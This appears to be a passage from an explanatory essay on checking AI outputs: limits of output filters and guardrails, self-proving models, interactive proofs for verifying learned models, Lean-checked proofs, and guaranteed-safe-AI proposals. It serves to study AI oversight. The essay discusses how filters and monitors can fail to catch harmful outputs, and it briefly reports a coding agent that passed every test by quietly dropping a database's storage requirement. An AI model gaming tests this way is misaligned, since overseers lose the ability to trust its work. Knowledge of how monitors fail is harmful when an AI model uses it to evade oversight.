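Output filtering is easier in one respect, because the filter receives both the request and the reply. But Ball and colleagues show that for every model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful replies no feasible filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem also constructs the definition of harm so that nobody can feasibly recognise harm from the text. Their realistic example is a business plan that cuts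 costs by quietly excluding certain customers. An output filter is easy to write when harm is easy to recognise, as with a dose above the maximum in a published table.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This goes further than their theorems, which rule out a filter that works for every model and every definition of harm. The theorems also don't cover safeguards that use the model's weights or internal values.

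Results from actual filters are less extreme. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters used more compute, but levelled off above zero for every combination of model and filter tested. A better filter might lower that rate further.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee a perfect guardrail in general, even if the guard is itself a language model. It adds that guardrails can still be effective, and that a monitor can fully enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action a program takes and can stop each one.

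The clinic could use such a monitor if the model enters prescriptions directly into the clinic's computer system. The monitor would block every dose above the published maximum, whether the cause was a mistake, a manipulated letter or a backdoor. It wouldn't stop the model from writing a misleading sentence that leads a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

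## Checking the answer instead of the computation

The clinic's dose monitor works no matter who or what wrote the prescription. This kind of check is possible wherever someone can state exactly what counts as a correct answer, and it often takes far less computation than a proof of inference.

Factoring large numbers is the standard example. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding them, but anyone can multiply the two numbers on paper in well under an hour. The check would be just as convincing if the factors had come from a language model or a lucky guess, so the person checking doesn't need a commitment, the weights or a record of the computation.

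Multiplying the two factors confirms that they produce the original number, but it doesn't show that they are prime. A model that reports finding no factors of a number p hasn't shown that p is prime either, because it may have missed some. It has to supply other evidence. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, suggest training a model to give the prime factors of p − 1, which make it easy to check that p is prime.

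### Models that prove each answer

That suggestion is an example of what Amit and colleagues call a self-proving model. The model gives an answer y to an input x and then answers questions from a fixed verifier V, a short program that people have written for one task. V must be sound: for every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover, it accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error. The model's verifiability is the probability that V accepts when the inputs come from a distribution μ:

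Pr[V accepts y after questioning the model], with x drawn from μ and y from the model.

A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. It then answers correctly with probability at least β − s. The bound β applies on average over μ, but soundness holds for every input. A user can therefore rely on an answer that V accepts, even if the model is usually wrong. If V rejects, the user has to try again or do without an answer.

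Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the model proves it by supplying the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that:

1. 18 divides both 252 and 198.
2. 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger. A claim of 9 would pass the first check but always fail the second, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The soundness error is zero because no wrong answer can pass both checks.

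The first training method, transcript learning, trains the model on example conversations in which the verifier accepted. An ordinary program that can solve the task usually produces these examples. In the second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts. Training makes an attempt more likely if the verifier accepts it and changes nothing otherwise. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so transcript learning comes first. A third version adds some intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples.

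Amit and colleagues used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

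The verifier would reject about 397 of every 1,000 answers from a model trained with plain transcript learning, and about 385 of those would be correct. With intermediate steps added to the training examples, it would reject only 40, of which about 26 would be correct. It rejects every wrong answer in both cases. The models trained with intermediate steps also proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps as their examples showed. Training on verifier feedback needed no examples of accepted proofs, but it took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

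The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but this model isn't needed because an ordinary program finds these divisors instantly. Each task also required its own model and verifier.

Training large models on verifier feedback has since become common, usually under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues describe it as their own method plus a term that limits how far the model changes. However, this training guarantees nothing about a later answer unless the user also runs the checker on it, and a model trained on checkable mathematics problems may be used mostly for questions that have no checker.

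Researchers have also tried people and language models as verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who reviews a model's answer and may make mistakes. Earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed that the reviewer was ideal and that the rounds of questions were independent. The newer paper separately bounds the effect of each assumption failing. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model checks the answers. The paper measures how well the model's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, but doesn't claim soundness. A measured error rate has the same limits as any other test result.

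### Checking that a model is nearly the best available

A buyer can also check a whole model this way. In the MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who claims to have trained a good model on good data, with 80% accuracy. The buyer can test the accuracy on a modest random sample. It is much harder to tell whether 80% is good, because the task may be so difficult that no model does better, or another model of the same kind may reach 95%.

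Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, made this question exact. Let H be a class of possible models, L(h) the error rate of the seller's model h, and L(H) the lowest error rate in the class. The buyer wants to know whether

L(h) ≤ α × L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small margin and α is 1, or 2 in a looser version. An honest seller must usually be able to convince the buyer. A dishonest seller, even with unlimited computing power, must almost never get the buyer to accept a model that breaks the inequality. The buyer draws labelled examples independently, so a seller can't pass by training on poor data and proving that the training ran correctly.

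The hard part is showing that no other model in the class does much better. Suppose each model in H flags patients whose blood measurement is above some threshold, and the seller's rule is wrong for 10% of patients. The seller claims that:

- 8% of patients have a measurement below 5 but need treatment.
- Another 8% have a measurement above 6 but don't need treatment.

A threshold of 5 or more misses everyone in the first group, and any lower threshold wrongly flags everyone in the second. Every rule in the class therefore misclassifies at least 8% of patients, so the seller's rule is within two percentage points of the best. The buyer needs only a random sample to confirm the sizes of the two groups.

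For a rule with d thresholds, the seller gives d pairs of groups. The buyer can use a statistical test to check whether all the sizes together match the seller's claims, instead of measuring each one separately. This gives the first result in the table, which ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class of models | Data needed to find a good model | Data needed to check one |
|---|---|---|
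| Rules with d thresholds | d random examples | √d random examples, for α = 2 |
| Functions built from a few simple patterns, including small decision trees | Answers for inputs the learner chooses | Random examples only |
| A specially constructed class | d random examples | d random examples |

If d is a million, the buyer needs on the order of 1,000 examples instead of a million. But α = 2 is a looser guarantee, so if the best rule errs on 8% of patients, the buyer might accept one that errs on slightly more than 16%.

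In the second case, the buyer chooses inputs for the seller to label, including some whose labels the buyer already knows. The seller can't tell which ones these are, so lying is risky, as with the hidden test tokens for private inference. The result assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that learning from random examples alone is hard, which cryptographers widely believe. The third case shows that checking isn't always easier than learning.

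*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds general tools and protocols for more classes of functions with yes-or-no inputs. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Mutreja and Shafer extended the approach to other statistical algorithms. These classes are still far simpler than language models. The guarantee also covers only average performance across patients, and even the best model in a class may perform poorly if the class is badly suited to the task.

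### Mathematics and code

Answer checking works on a large scale in mathematics, because proof assistants such as Lean can check arguments that no person has time to read. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses several cases in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One is Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3.

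Once Lean has accepted such a proof, readers don't have to trust the company or follow every step, but they still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, as with FlashProve's soundness theorem. Lean would also accept a proof of a statement that covered only n = 3, for example.

Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. A statement weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

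Buzzard also looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader could wrongly assume that Lean had checked the main result of any paper that came with Lean code.

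Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made it false. Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Buzzard could compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only after the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

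Developers can use the same method for software. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and could keep a change only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark, it compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, while a version in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Some other programs were faster than both.

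Tests alone can miss serious failures. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed every test. A proof that the database returns whatever users put into it would have ruled this out. But proofs cover only the properties someone thought to specify. A program that returns every file unchanged also satisfies lean-zip's theorem, although it compresses nothing, so the developers need the benchmarks too.

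### Answers that depend on human judgment

Many tasks have no complete formal definition because part of the answer depends on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, where a lawyer has to judge whether each passage is right. The paper treats the lawyer as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose reasoning can't be inspected. The aim is for a model to prove its result while the lawyer answers only a few questions.

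Other researchers had shown that this is impossible in general. If a result changes whenever a single judgment changes, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues found two kinds of task where it is possible:

- The result stays the same even if a small share of the judgments are wrong. The number of judgments to check then depends mainly on how large that share can be, not on the length of the contract.
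- The oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. A single question is then enough, if the prover has limited computing power. A database can be put into this form, but human judgment has no known formula.

Suppose a contract requires 10,000 judgments and the result is still acceptable if up to 1% of them are wrong. If the model falsified more than 1%, checking 300 at random would find at least one falsified judgment with 95% probability. The rest of the protocol shows that the judgments answered the right questions and were combined correctly.

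In the clinic's spring audit, a few wrong verdicts among 3,000 would hardly change the overall score. Advice to one patient may not tolerate such errors, because a single overlooked allergy can make it dangerous.

An older proposal, debate, has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. It can handle tasks that lack this tolerance, but it assumes the models are equally capable and one of them is truthful.

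### Proofs about effects in the world

"Never recommend more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" is a rule about the model's output. "Never cause liver damage" is a rule about what happens afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs for rules of the second kind as well. They propose combining three components:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
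2. A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
3. A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, which means having no world model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, level 3 is a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. The paper ranks specifications on a similar scale, from no specification to one that covers everything people want.

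Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that never gives harmful advice would be an especially difficult case. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and their circumstances, so the world model would have to be very detailed. A rule against advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's main critics, argues that nobody will be able to build the necessary world model for most serious risks in the near future. For example, engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander, which helped rule out design errors but didn't prove that the landing would succeed. To prove that a new virus is harmless, scientists would need to predict its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the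 life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating one would also require detailed measurements of the body's starting state.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one such proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The proposal's first reply to this kind of objection is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan shown to be safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. A trustworthy value for ε is hard to find. Showing by testing that ε is below one in a million takes about three million independent observations without an error.

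Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good world models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. This argument seems incomplete, because predicting that one plan will work is easier than showing that no output will cause harm, and the system's predictions may be in a form that nobody can audit.

Their way of handling how hard people are to predict is to include a whole range of possible behaviour in the world model and prove safety for all of it. This can work for a robot that must stop no matter how a pedestrian moves. It works less well for medical advice, because no advice is safe if the range includes a doctor who could misread any sentence.

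Their most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, but the assumptions may still be false. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents could learn world models that formal tools can analyse, and points to methods that measure the error of a simplified model. It presents this as a direction for research.

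Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could submit a software or hardware design with a proof, and a trusted program could check the proof with little computation. The two sides disagree less on this point, since Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

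The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, has moved in the same direction. It funded a programme based on these ideas and directed by Dalrymple. ARIA (2025) reports that the programme dropped its planned machine-learning track and broadened its work on mathematical tools, including tools for verifying software and hardware. A later update, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. In both fields, engineers can often write down exactly what a system should do.

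Dickson also objects that customers can't tell whether a safety proof for a chatbot applies to the chatbot they are using. Commitments and proofs of inference can largely solve that problem, but they don't help with the missing world model.

### The clinic's questions

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, the prescribed dose is 15 mg per kg, and the medicine contains 24 mg per ml. The model recommends 12.5 ml. The clinic can check that 12.5 × 24 and 15 × 20 are both 300. The clinic doesn't need a language model for such an easy calculation, although the model might be useful for finding the numbers in the record.

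Checking an answer saves more work when the answer is hard to find. A patient who takes 12 medicines may need a timetable that keeps some of them apart, schedules others with meals and avoids doses at night. The model may have to search many combinations to find such a timetable, but a short program can check it immediately.

| Question | How to check the answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
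| What volume contains the prescribed dose? | Multiply | A wrong weight or prescription |
| Do any of the 12 medicines interact? | Look up all 66 pairs in a published table | Interactions that aren't in the table |
| Does this timetable follow the rules? | Compare the times with each rule | Rules that don't suit the patient |
| Does the referral letter mention kidney disease? | If yes, find the passage the model quotes | A quotation taken out of context; a false "no" |
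| Does the patient have pneumonia? | Examine the patient and order further tests | Errors in the examination or tests |
| Will this advice harm the patient? | No complete check in advance | – |

The first three checks need no trust in the model. The fourth works only when the answer is "yes", which a quotation can support. Someone has to read the whole letter to confirm a "no".

A diagnosis is different because the record doesn't contain enough information to settle it. Two patients with identical records can have different illnesses, so no program that sees only the record can be right about both. Later tests may reveal the correct diagnosis, which helps the clinic measure how often the model is wrong, but they may come too late to help the patient.

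The clinic can still ask the model to separate its advice into parts, and then check the parts that have exact answers. The doctor should see which parts passed and which nobody has checked, because a correctly calculated dose of the wrong drug would pass the first check in the table.
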